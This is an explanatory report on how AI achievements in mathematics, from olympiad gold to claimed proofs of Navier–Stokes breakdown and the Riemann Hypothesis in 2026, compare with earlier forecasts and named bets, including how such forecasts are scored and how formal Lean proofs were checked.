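# AI mathematics milestones that arrived earlier than forecasters expected

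## How to tell whether a milestone came early

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six proof problems for secondary-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in 2022 a panel of superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, gave that outcome a probability of 2.3%.

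Since 2021, people have made predictions about many AI milestones in mathematics, including Olympiad gold, scores on school contest problems and the solution of famous open problems. Many of these milestones came sooner than most forecasters expected. The predictions come from bets, prize competitions and surveys, which rarely used the same wording. Comparing them requires simple arithmetic and a clear definition of "early".

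### Probabilities, odds and dates

A probability forecast is the probability a person gives to a stated event, usually one with a deadline. The stakes of a bet also imply a probability. Suppose a bettor risks an amount R to win an amount W, with probability p of winning. The average gain is pW − (1 − p)R, which is zero when p equals the break-even probability, R/(R + W). The bet is worth taking only if the bettor thinks the event is more likely than that.

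Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, disagreed about how likely it was that an AI would be able to win olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16% (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). They staked their reputations and no money, but a commenter worked out a play-money version at odds of 9 to 1, with Yudkowsky risking 37 units to win 333. He would break even on average if the probability were 37/370, or 10%. Since 10% lies between the two forecasts, both men would expect to profit. If their forecasts were exactly 8% and 16%, Christiano would expect to gain about 7 units and Yudkowsky about 22. Accepting a bet therefore shows only whether a person's forecast is above or below the break-even probability, not by how much.

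Prediction markets work the same way. A share that costs 52 cents and pays one dollar if the event happens has a break-even probability of 52%. The price is a looser guide to belief for distant events, because traders cannot use their money until the market closes. One trader in the same discussion had pushed a market on olympiad gold down from 58% to 40% and thought it was a very good bet, but still complained that it would mostly tie up the money.

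Other forecasters give a median date, the date by which a forecaster, or the middle member of a group, sees a 50% chance that the milestone will have happened. The distance between an event and the median date means little without knowing how widely the forecast was spread. One snapshot from Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question on a site that pools its users' forecasts, has a median of 12 June 2026. The users put a quarter of their probability before 14 March 2025 and another quarter after 27 June 2028. By that forecast, a win in the summer of 2025 would have been somewhat early and quite unremarkable.

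How early a milestone came also depends on when the forecast was made. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), a commentary on the olympiad result, lists the median forecast for AI gold as 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. The gold came 18 years before the first of these dates and about one year before the last.

### What counts as the event

A resolution is the ruling on a forecast question or bet, made under rules that the parties fixed beforehand. Small differences in those rules can reverse the ruling. The Metaculus question requires an open-source AI. The bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* has similar conditions but drops that requirement and names a third person to settle disputes. Both require the AI to take the current year's exam, which excludes systems that have already seen the problems. Mantic's *Will an AI win a gold medal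 on International Math Olympiad* reproduces a market page with different terms. These require human time limits, proofs in either ordinary or formal language, and a report published within a month of the contest.

A closed system with a gold-level score could satisfy two of these three sets of rules but fail the Metaculus one. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists a market whose outcome depended on two named prizes. In the last trades it lists, a "Yes" share cost a tenth of a cent, probably because traders expected nobody to win either prize by the end of the year, whatever AI systems scored at the olympiad.

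Test conditions are also a source of dispute. In remarks reprinted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, the mathematician Terence Tao asked readers to imagine a human team that has several days per problem, or can use computer algebra, or has a leader who submits only the best of six attempts and quietly withdraws if none is good. Under such conditions, students who could not count on bronze in the standard competition might reliably win gold. Tao declined to comment on any AI result whose developers had not disclosed their method in advance.

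### Surprise in bits

A forecaster's surprise, in bits, is log2(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A probability of 50% gives 1 bit, 25% gives 2 bits, and each further halving adds 1 bit. The superforecasters' 2.3% gives about 5.4 bits.

In an invented example, Anna gives an event a 10% chance, Ben gives it 40%, and it happens. Anna's surprise is log2(10), about 3.3 bits, and Ben's is log2(2.5), about 1.3 bits, so Ben gains 2 bits on Anna. If the event had not happened, the relevant probabilities would have been Anna's 90% and Ben's 60%, and Anna would have gained about 0.6 bits on Ben. When two forecasters both think an event is unlikely, the one who gave it the higher probability gains more if it happens than they lose if it doesn't.

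Two bits are a factor of four, so an observer who had trusted Anna and Ben equally should now give Ben four times Anna's weight. An observer who had good reason to trust Anna ten times as much would still favour her, by 10 to 4. Christiano and Yudkowsky also measured their bet in bits. Christiano put the chance of a gold medal at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%, so Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit if it happened and Christiano an eighth of a bit if it didn't. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable not to update much.

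This is the log score that forecasting platforms use, apart from the base of the logarithm. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, by a Metaculus employee, explains its main advantage, which is that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe.

A forecaster can be surprised without having made an error. A roll of a fair die carries 2.6 bits of surprise whichever face comes up, and a forecaster who divides the possible scores on a test into ten equally likely bands will record 3.3 bits whatever the score. Bits are therefore safe for comparing two people on the same question, but they can mislead when used to compare results across questions with different numbers of possible answers.

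### Why one surprise proves little

Even if Anna's 10% was exactly right, the event still happens one time in ten. Luck can also affect how hard the test is. An olympiad paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that the 2025 paper had only one hard problem, based on difficulty ratings by the US team coach Evan Chen. The AI systems solved the other five problems, which was just enough for gold. On a typical paper, the same systems might have missed gold, and the forecasters' doubts about them would have seemed justified.

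The better test is calibration. Forecasters are calibrated if about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance happen, and likewise at 20%, 50% and so on. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of twenty independent events, about two should happen. Six or more would happen by luck only about 1% of the time, so six would be real evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

Telling accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes a lot of questions. In *The forecasting proficiency test*, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters, puts the number at around 100. Even that may be too few. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* used a simulation to compare a forecaster who knew the true probabilities with others whose forecasts contained random noise. With 100 questions, a fairly large gap in skill was statistically significant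 less than half the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of runs.

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated tournaments of 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many weaker ones had errors that happened to point towards what occurred. This is a reason for caution about anyone who turned out to be right about olympiad gold, because in a large enough crowd someone will be right by luck.

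Aldous' model treats the contestants' errors as independent, and he grants that this is unrealistic, since people who judge from the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. If a hundred forecasters all underestimate AI's progress in mathematics because they extrapolate from the same few weak AI models, their errors are closer to one mistake than to a hundred independent ones. The questions are also correlated, because faster general progress in AI would bring many milestones forward at once. Six surprises out of twenty would then be much weaker evidence than the 1% figure suggests.

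### Three meanings of "early"

People call a milestone early when forecasters had given it a low probability. This is what the 2.3% shows, and bits measure it.

People also call a milestone early when it arrives before the forecasters' median date. This is a much weaker claim than saying that forecasters thought it unlikely to happen by then. If forecasters are well calibrated, half of all milestones should arrive before their median dates, so a single case is no more remarkable than a coin landing heads. If forecasters gave a milestone less than an even chance of happening by a certain day, and it happened by then, it must have beaten their median date. But a milestone can beat the median date without having looked at all unlikely.

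Finally, a milestone in mathematics can be early relative to other skills, meaning that it beat expectations by more than the other skills did in forecasts by the same people. Only this comparison bears on whether mathematics is special. If the forecasters underestimated progress equally in every skill, the surprise in mathematics reflects the pace of AI in general, or the forecasters themselves. For example, qumeric (2022) posed a question about the informatics olympiad, a programming contest, in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*. The community's date was 28 November 2025, and the question resolved as of 3 February 2025, nearly ten months sooner. A list of mathematics milestones that beat their median dates would omit this result and make mathematics look more unusual than it was.

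The 2022 panel's forecasts allow a first, limited comparison between mathematics and general knowledge. Its superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the score that AI later reached on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and 7.2% to the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. The panel's domain experts, who knew the field but had no special forecasting record, gave 21.4% for MATH and 25% for MMLU. On these figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, the MATH result surprised the experts slightly more than the MMLU result did, and the superforecasters slightly less. Olympiad gold surprised both groups more than either result.

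A skill can arrive later than forecast and still be early relative to other skills. If forecasters expected mathematics and another skill to be automated in the same year, but mathematics came one year late and the other skill four years late, then mathematics was easier to automate, relative to the other skill, than they had thought. The comparison is fair only if the forecasters considered the two targets about equally demanding, which is hard to arrange.

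### The tasks

"Mathematics" covers several tasks, and a system can be good at one and poor at another. Contest answers are the simplest to score. On the AIME, an American school competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it at once. However, a system can reach a right answer through bad reasoning.

A written proof has to convince a reader at every step. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said after the 2025 result that Olympiad proofs run to pages and take experts hours to grade. Epoch AI describes such proofs as a middle case, because no program can verify them automatically but mathematicians have very clear standards for a valid proof.

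A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a program check every step. A system can therefore practise without a human grader by trying proofs and keeping those that pass. The program checks the proof only against the statement as someone wrote it in the formal language, so a person must judge whether that statement captures what people meant.

A former member of South Korea's olympiad team, commenting on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, contrasted olympiad problems with open problems, which nobody has solved. An olympiad problem, the commenter said, has a solution of about a page, fits a time limit and certainly can be solved, while an open problem may have none of these properties and may turn out to be false. Others thought the gap was smaller. One replied that not knowing whether a claim is true only about doubles the work, since a machine can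 try to prove and disprove it in parallel. Another said that research in some fields is easier than the hardest olympiad problems, because much of it combines known results that no single person has had time to read.

The difference in duration is harder to dispute. Olympiad contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, while high-quality research takes months or years, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Litt had worked since 2017 on a problem he solved in a recent paper.

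Duration also links mathematics to the agentic and dangerous skills it is being compared with. An agentic skill is the ability to carry out long tasks with tools, such as operating a computer or running a software project. Researchers often measure it by a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A dangerous skill is one that could cause large harm if someone misused it or nobody controlled it, such as cyberattack or help with biological weapons. The two overlap, since a serious cyberattack is a long task with tools. Both are harder to date than an olympiad gold medal, because the olympiad has a new exam every July and a published threshold for gold. The date on which an AI became able to help with a biological weapon depends on which tests someone ran and where they set the threshold.

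## What AI achieved in mathematics, and when

In 2021 the best AI models solved about 7% of the school competition problems in MATH. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The table lists the main steps in between, with their status in early December 2026.

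| Milestone | Date | System and human role | How checked | Open or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3% on MATH | June 2022 | Google's Minerva | Answer key | Little |
| Olympiad silver standard, four of six problems | July 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof; people translated the problems into formal language | Formal proofs; *Nature* paper in November 2025 | The system took far longer than contestants may |
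| Olympiad gold standard, five of six problems | July 2025 | Experimental language models from Google and OpenAI | Expert graders read the proofs | Whether it showed any new ability |
| Erdős unit distance conjecture | 20 May 2026 | A language model from OpenAI | Apparently formalised in Lean within a week | Whether it counts as the first notable open problem |
| Perfect olympiad scores | July 2026 | Companies' own systems | Company claims | Official status |
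| 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Answer key | The problem set had changed since 2025 |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with an outside force | 8 September 2026 | About 10,000 OpenAI agents, coordinated by mathematicians | Lean, by OpenAI | Credit to earlier work; acceptance by mathematicians |
| Several hundred research manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | One OpenAI model, mostly with a single prompt per problem | Lean for part of them | Papers without a Lean proof |
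| Navier–Stokes breakdown without an outside force | 20 November 2026 | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI | Lean and a numerical certificate | Certificate unreleased in late November |
| Riemann Hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | Alpöge with an unreleased version of Claude | Lean, with several independent checkers | Nobody fully understands the proof; prize undecided |

### Benchmark scores

Each problem in the MATH benchmark has one final answer, which a program checks against a key. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific text, scored 50.3% in June 2022. By April 2024 the best score was 87.8%. These dates are fairly firm because the scoring requires little judgment. Scores become less informative as they approach 100%, because they have little room left to rise. Published problems can also end up in a model's training data, in which case the model may partly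 remember the answers.

Epoch AI built FrontierMath as a much harder test of the same kind. Its problems also have answers that a program can check, and those in its top level, Tier 4, resemble research questions. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a version that Epoch AI had since corrected. Corrections would have raised scores somewhat, because right answers get no credit when the answer key is wrong, but they can hardly explain most of the increase.

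### The olympiad

Contestants at the IMO take two exams, each with three problems and lasting four and a half hours. Every problem is worth seven points, and markers give full credit only for a complete proof.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a second system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the Lean proof language, dates the *Nature* paper on this result to November 2025.

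In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each used a general language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, without the translation or extra days that earlier systems had needed. Both models solved the same five problems. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own.

Companies claimed perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad. Such scores are official only if the olympiad's own markers graded the proofs. Once systems reach the maximum of 42 points, the contest can no longer measure their progress.

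### Why the 2025 gold medal taught little

The unusual 2025 exam also led Epoch AI to argue that the gold medals were weak evidence of new ability. On Evan Chen's difficulty scale, 5 is very easy for an olympiad problem and 50 is "brutal". The systems solved five problems, rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. Neither found the right final answer to the sixth, which was rated 50. Since 2000, only one other exam has had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems have been rated 50.

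AI had already solved harder problems than the five. One of the four problems AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. In May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the USAMO, an American contest with the same format. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already publicly available, solved the problem rated 25 from the 2025 olympiad in the best of its four attempts for MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems. For each attempt, the model wrote 32 candidate solutions and chose one by judging them against each other in pairs.

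The 2025 paper therefore had no problems in the difficulty range where new ability would have shown. A system that could only just solve problems rated 25 would have scored the same as one that could solve problems rated 45.

Epoch AI also read the proofs. The hardest of the five problems concerns a rule about which whole numbers divide which others, and it becomes solvable once someone tries the obvious step of substituting prime numbers. The easiest problem, about lines that cover a triangular array of points, gave the systems more trouble. A person can see from a picture that removing one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the systems needed paragraphs of algebra to prove this.

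The best evidence against Epoch AI's view is that no publicly available model solved that easiest problem on MathArena. Epoch AI guessed that the experimental models solved it only because they had more time to think, but did credit them with an advance in reliability. Each had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. A bet on a gold medal would have depended on that reliability. Epoch AI's critique weakens the inference from the medal to research ability, but doesn't cast doubt on the medal itself.

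A yearly contest gives only a rough date for when AI gained an ability. If a system becomes good enough in August, nobody sees it at an olympiad until the following July. If abilities are equally likely to arrive at any time of year, the average delay is six months. The pass mark and the mix of problems add more noise. With one more point in 2024, AI would have reached the gold threshold a year sooner, though only under rules that allowed days of computing. A more typical set of problems in 2025 might have delayed gold until 2026. The July 2025 date is therefore uncertain by about a year in each direction, and chance features of the contest could explain why a forecast missed it by a year.

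### The first open problems

Open problems have no answer key or fixed date. They also vary widely in difficulty, so the date of the "first open problem solved by AI" depends on how notable the problem has to be. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of which few people have worked on. Lean FRO's entries for January 2026 include proofs that people and AI produced together for previously open Erdős problems.

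On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a larger result, on Erdős' unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had resolved a "somewhat famous" problem.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long argued for checking proofs by computer, wrote about a counterexample from that month, apparently this one, in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. He first asked whether anyone had formalised it in Lean, and nobody had. Less than a week later, on 26 May, the Fields medallist Mike Freedman wrote to him that the system built by Freedman's company, Logical Intelligence, had done so.

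OpenAI announced ten more results in August. By then the pace of formalisation was also drawing attention. Buzzard has led a community effort since 2024 to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Anthropic reported that Claude, working largely on its own, produced a complete formal proof in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* gives its length as 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems in the final argument. Buzzard compiled the code himself but said that it taught mathematicians nothing about mathematics. The proof was already known, and Claude turned it into a form that a program could check.

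### Navier–Stokes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

Another of the seven problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or the equations can break down, with part of the fluid reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Proving that flows always stay smooth would require an argument that covers every possible flow, but one example of breakdown would be enough to disprove it.

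OpenAI announced such an example on 8 September 2026. In it, a vortex spirals inward while stretching into a long, thin strand (Smithsonian Magazine, 2026). About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, according to the NURE Department of Applied Mathematics at a Ukrainian university.

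Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress he had made with Alpöge. Their work built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the next day that it also relied on Lean. Alpöge and Buckmaster showed that certain fluid equations can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's result also includes a force, which doesn't by itself disqualify the solution because the official wording of the prize problem allows one, but most mathematicians would find a breakdown without a force more striking.

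The two groups then argued over credit. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

It is also unclear how much people contributed to OpenAI's proof. Daily Baltic reported that the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not act as subject experts. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) noted that OpenAI's own paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. Critics claimed that OpenAI had relied on earlier research more than it disclosed. The Israeli newspaper Globes, summarising a BBC report from early December, wrote that mathematicians still had less confidence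 in this proof than in the Riemann one.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper with a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down with no external force acting on it. The proof depends partly on a numerical certificate, a record of calculations that others can check. They had not yet released the certificate when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* appeared, and nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement matched the real problem. This claim therefore has less support than Alpöge's claim about the Riemann Hypothesis, made the same day.

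### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Three without Lean proofs were withdrawn soon after, leaving 719. These counts, from the newsletter thezvi (2026), are the best supported. Understanding AI later reported 706 "significant results" without explaining the figure, which may exclude minor papers or reflect later withdrawals. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and the number of families is a better guide to how many separate advances there were.

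One of the manuscripts concerns multiplying matrices, or large tables of numbers, a calculation that takes up much of the world's computing. For tables with n rows and n columns, the number of steps grows roughly as a power of n. The new result lowers the best proven power from about 2.37 to 2.25, though nobody has yet found a practical case where the new method is faster. Another manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career.

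Most of the results came from a single prompt and took an average of three hours of computing per solution found. The model tried about 4,000 problems and left more than 3,000 unsolved, even if every manuscript settled a different one. A forecaster who had picked one of the 4,000 in advance would probably have picked one that stayed open.

A release like this gives hundreds of milestones the same publication date, although AI may have been able to reach each one earlier. One developer said his agents had already solved some of the problems with models available before October.

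### The Riemann Hypothesis

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 become rarer as numbers grow, in a regular pattern that mathematicians had observed but could not fully prove. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked this pattern to a function of complex numbers, now called the Riemann zeta function. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it can be drawn as a point in the plane. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these other points have real part one half, which puts them on a single vertical line. If the hypothesis is true, the frequency of primes always stays close to its expected value.

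AI had made progress on the problem twice before November. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros that provably lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which rules out zeros in a strip of constant width. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a region that narrows further up the plane.

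Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, never expected to see even the October result in his lifetime. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. He found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof, which combined things that people had tried separately.

Alpöge described the new proof in a four-page note. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler part of mathematics. Stepanov's argument uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that his timeline of the work runs from October to 16 November. Alpöge chose the approach, but wrote that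 Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

### How others checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as an archive of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The archive had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, which is probably more Lean than people had ever written by hand. Nobody could read it in a reasonable time, but readers can trust a formal proof without following every line.

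Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel can confirm that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. The rest of the software helps people and AI models write proofs, and mistakes there matter little if the kernel rejects faulty results. An AI model can propose thousands of wrong arguments without making the one that passes less reliable. The remaining risks are that the code proves the wrong statement, contains a hidden assumption or exploits a bug in the kernel.

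On 21 November, a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is the shared library of formal mathematics that Lean users maintain. The communities applied four criteria:

1. **The statement is the right one.** The Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib before Alpöge's release, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined its wording.
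2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran Alpöge's library without errors and obtained the same exported file of the raw proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers made a separate file with only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Two independent tools then compared it with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including Lean's official kernel and others that third parties had written in different programming languages.

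The third criterion guards against someone redefining a familiar term deep inside a long library, so that a theorem looks like the Riemann Hypothesis but is much easier to prove. Comparing the final theorem with a clean copy of the original exposes such a change. The checkers also worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere with them.

Using several kernels reduces the risk from software bugs. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledged, but separately written kernels are unlikely to share one. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. This addresses the worry that Lean's underlying logic might be flawed.

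The communities' statement covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed the generalised version, which applies to a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and on which many other theorems depend. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a separate check of five theorems that include this version. All 175,187 modules compiled on computers at the University of Waterloo. Lean lets an author assume a statement without proving it, but the five theorems used only its three standard axioms. An independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which they depend and found no errors.

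On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reported a day later that all 794 modules of the compact edition compiled and that six kernels accepted it. The first proof was therefore long mostly because of how Claude and Alpöge had written it, and mathematicians may be able to study the argument sooner than the original length suggested.

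### What formal checking leaves open

A checked proof can leave people without an explanation. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI models. The second draft, of 22 November, has 265 pages and derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, a bound on a sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

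Some mathematicians thought the proof should not have been released in this state. In a press report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Terence Tao appreciated the progress but said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Both objections concern what mathematicians want from a proof, not whether this one is correct, and forecast questions about whether AI will "solve" a problem seldom specify those expectations.

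Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo said the paper was not ready for publication. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* reported that several readers had since used AI to identify possible problems in the argument.

The Clay Institute will consider a prize only after a solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the award, according to International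 Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize for Navier–Stokes.

The date on which AI first solved a Millennium Prize Problem is 8 September 2026 if OpenAI's announcement is enough, or 21 November 2026 if a formal proof must be independently certified. The Clay Institute could not give an award for either problem before late 2028 under its current rules.

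## Wagers and public predictions by named people

The best-known bets on AI and mathematics were about whether AI would win Olympiad gold. Two depended entirely on that result, and a third included it among seven possible achievements. A fourth, from March 2025, was about research papers. In all four, the side that expected faster progress came out ahead.

| Bet | What AI had to do | Stakes | Break-even probability | Outcome |
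|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky against Paul Christiano, 2022 | Reach olympiad gold by 2025 | Reputation | None; the forecasts were 16% and 8% | Yudkowsky won in 2025 |
| A forum user against Michael Vassar, 2023 | Reach olympiad gold by 2026 | $500 | Depends on both stakes | The 2025 gold appears to meet the terms |
| Two takers against Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022 | Achieve at least two of seven things | Up to $1,000 from Barnett and Besiroglu | 50% by 2026, or 75% by 2030 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
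| Besiroglu against Daniel Litt, 2025 | Write papers of *Annals of Mathematics* quality by 2030 | $250 against $750 | 25% | Litt conceded in August 2026 |

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on olympiad gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky first compared forecasts in November 2021, and Christiano published the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in 2022. He put the chance of an AI winning gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%. The AI would have to keep to the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an open invitation to build a gold-medal system. Christiano had started with a lower figure but raised it after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, because four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold and an AI might get a favorable set of problems in one of the four years.

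He was more confident about the hardest problem on each paper, giving an AI less than a 4% chance of solving it in any of the four years. His rule was that problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

A former juror of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a similar contest with harder problems, thought gold was much easier for a machine than Christiano's two figures implied. In 2015, for example, four of the five easiest problems were of types that specialised software might handle. Such a program could have scored 35 points even if it could not attempt the hardest problem. Another commenter would have bet the other way, because a problem that is very hard for people may have a one-line proof for a machine.

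The juror's scenario is close to what happened. In 2025 the AI systems won gold without solving problem 6. AlphaProof had solved a very hard problem a year earlier, but it took far longer than the time limits allowed. The event Christiano gave a 4% chance therefore appears not to have happened. Yudkowsky had never offered a rival probability for it, so Christiano gained no credit.

The two men also used different deadlines. Christiano's wording requires an AI built before the olympiad in question, so a system had to exist before the July 2025 exam to count. Yudkowsky disliked a Grand Challenge rule that developers must release the AI as open source before the contest, and he restated his forecast as at least 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". If a company had first built a gold-level system in October 2025 and tested it on that summer's paper, each man could have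 claimed to be right under his own wording.

Google's and OpenAI's systems took the exam in July, so the difference in deadlines did not matter. When OpenAI announced its result, one commenter thought it came close to the standards of the bet but did not yet meet them, while another thought it met Yudkowsky's wording. The play-money market on the question later resolved yes, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

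Both Yudkowsky and Christiano considered gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano only 8%. Yudkowsky won, gaining one bit over Christiano because his probability was twice as high. In terms of surprise, the result was 2.64 bits for Yudkowsky and 3.64 for Christiano. Without gold, Christiano would have gained only 0.13 bits.

Neither man could expect to gain much from the bet. By their own forecasts, Christiano's expected gain was 0.04 bits (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1) and Yudkowsky's was 0.05 bits (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13). Christiano acknowledged that learning from such bets is slow and wished they had more of them. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky could get more credit by publicly naming a higher probability. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits if an AI won gold and lost 0.44 bits if none did. Yudkowsky did not raise his figure, and Christiano treated it as exactly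 16%.

A commenter thought that one bit of evidence, which would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, was far too much, and suggested multiplying it by about 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed, because the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while observers wanted to know whose general picture of AI was right. But he had said in advance how a gold medal would change his own views on when powerful AI would arrive.

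### The $500 bet with Michael Vassar

The second bet on gold came after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. A forum user bet Michael Vassar $500 that an AI would win by 2026. Vassar is a former president of the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. The two agreed on Twitter to let the writer Zvi Mowshowitz settle any dispute.

The bettor believed that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at any fundamental ability. The bettor also thought that many people had no settled view on this and would accept any outcome without surprise. A public bet might push them to commit to a view beforehand.

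One commenter put the chance of gold by 2026 at 30–35%, but only for an AI that had not trained on earlier contest problems. This condition was not part of the bet, and others thought it was unfair because human contestants practise on past papers too.

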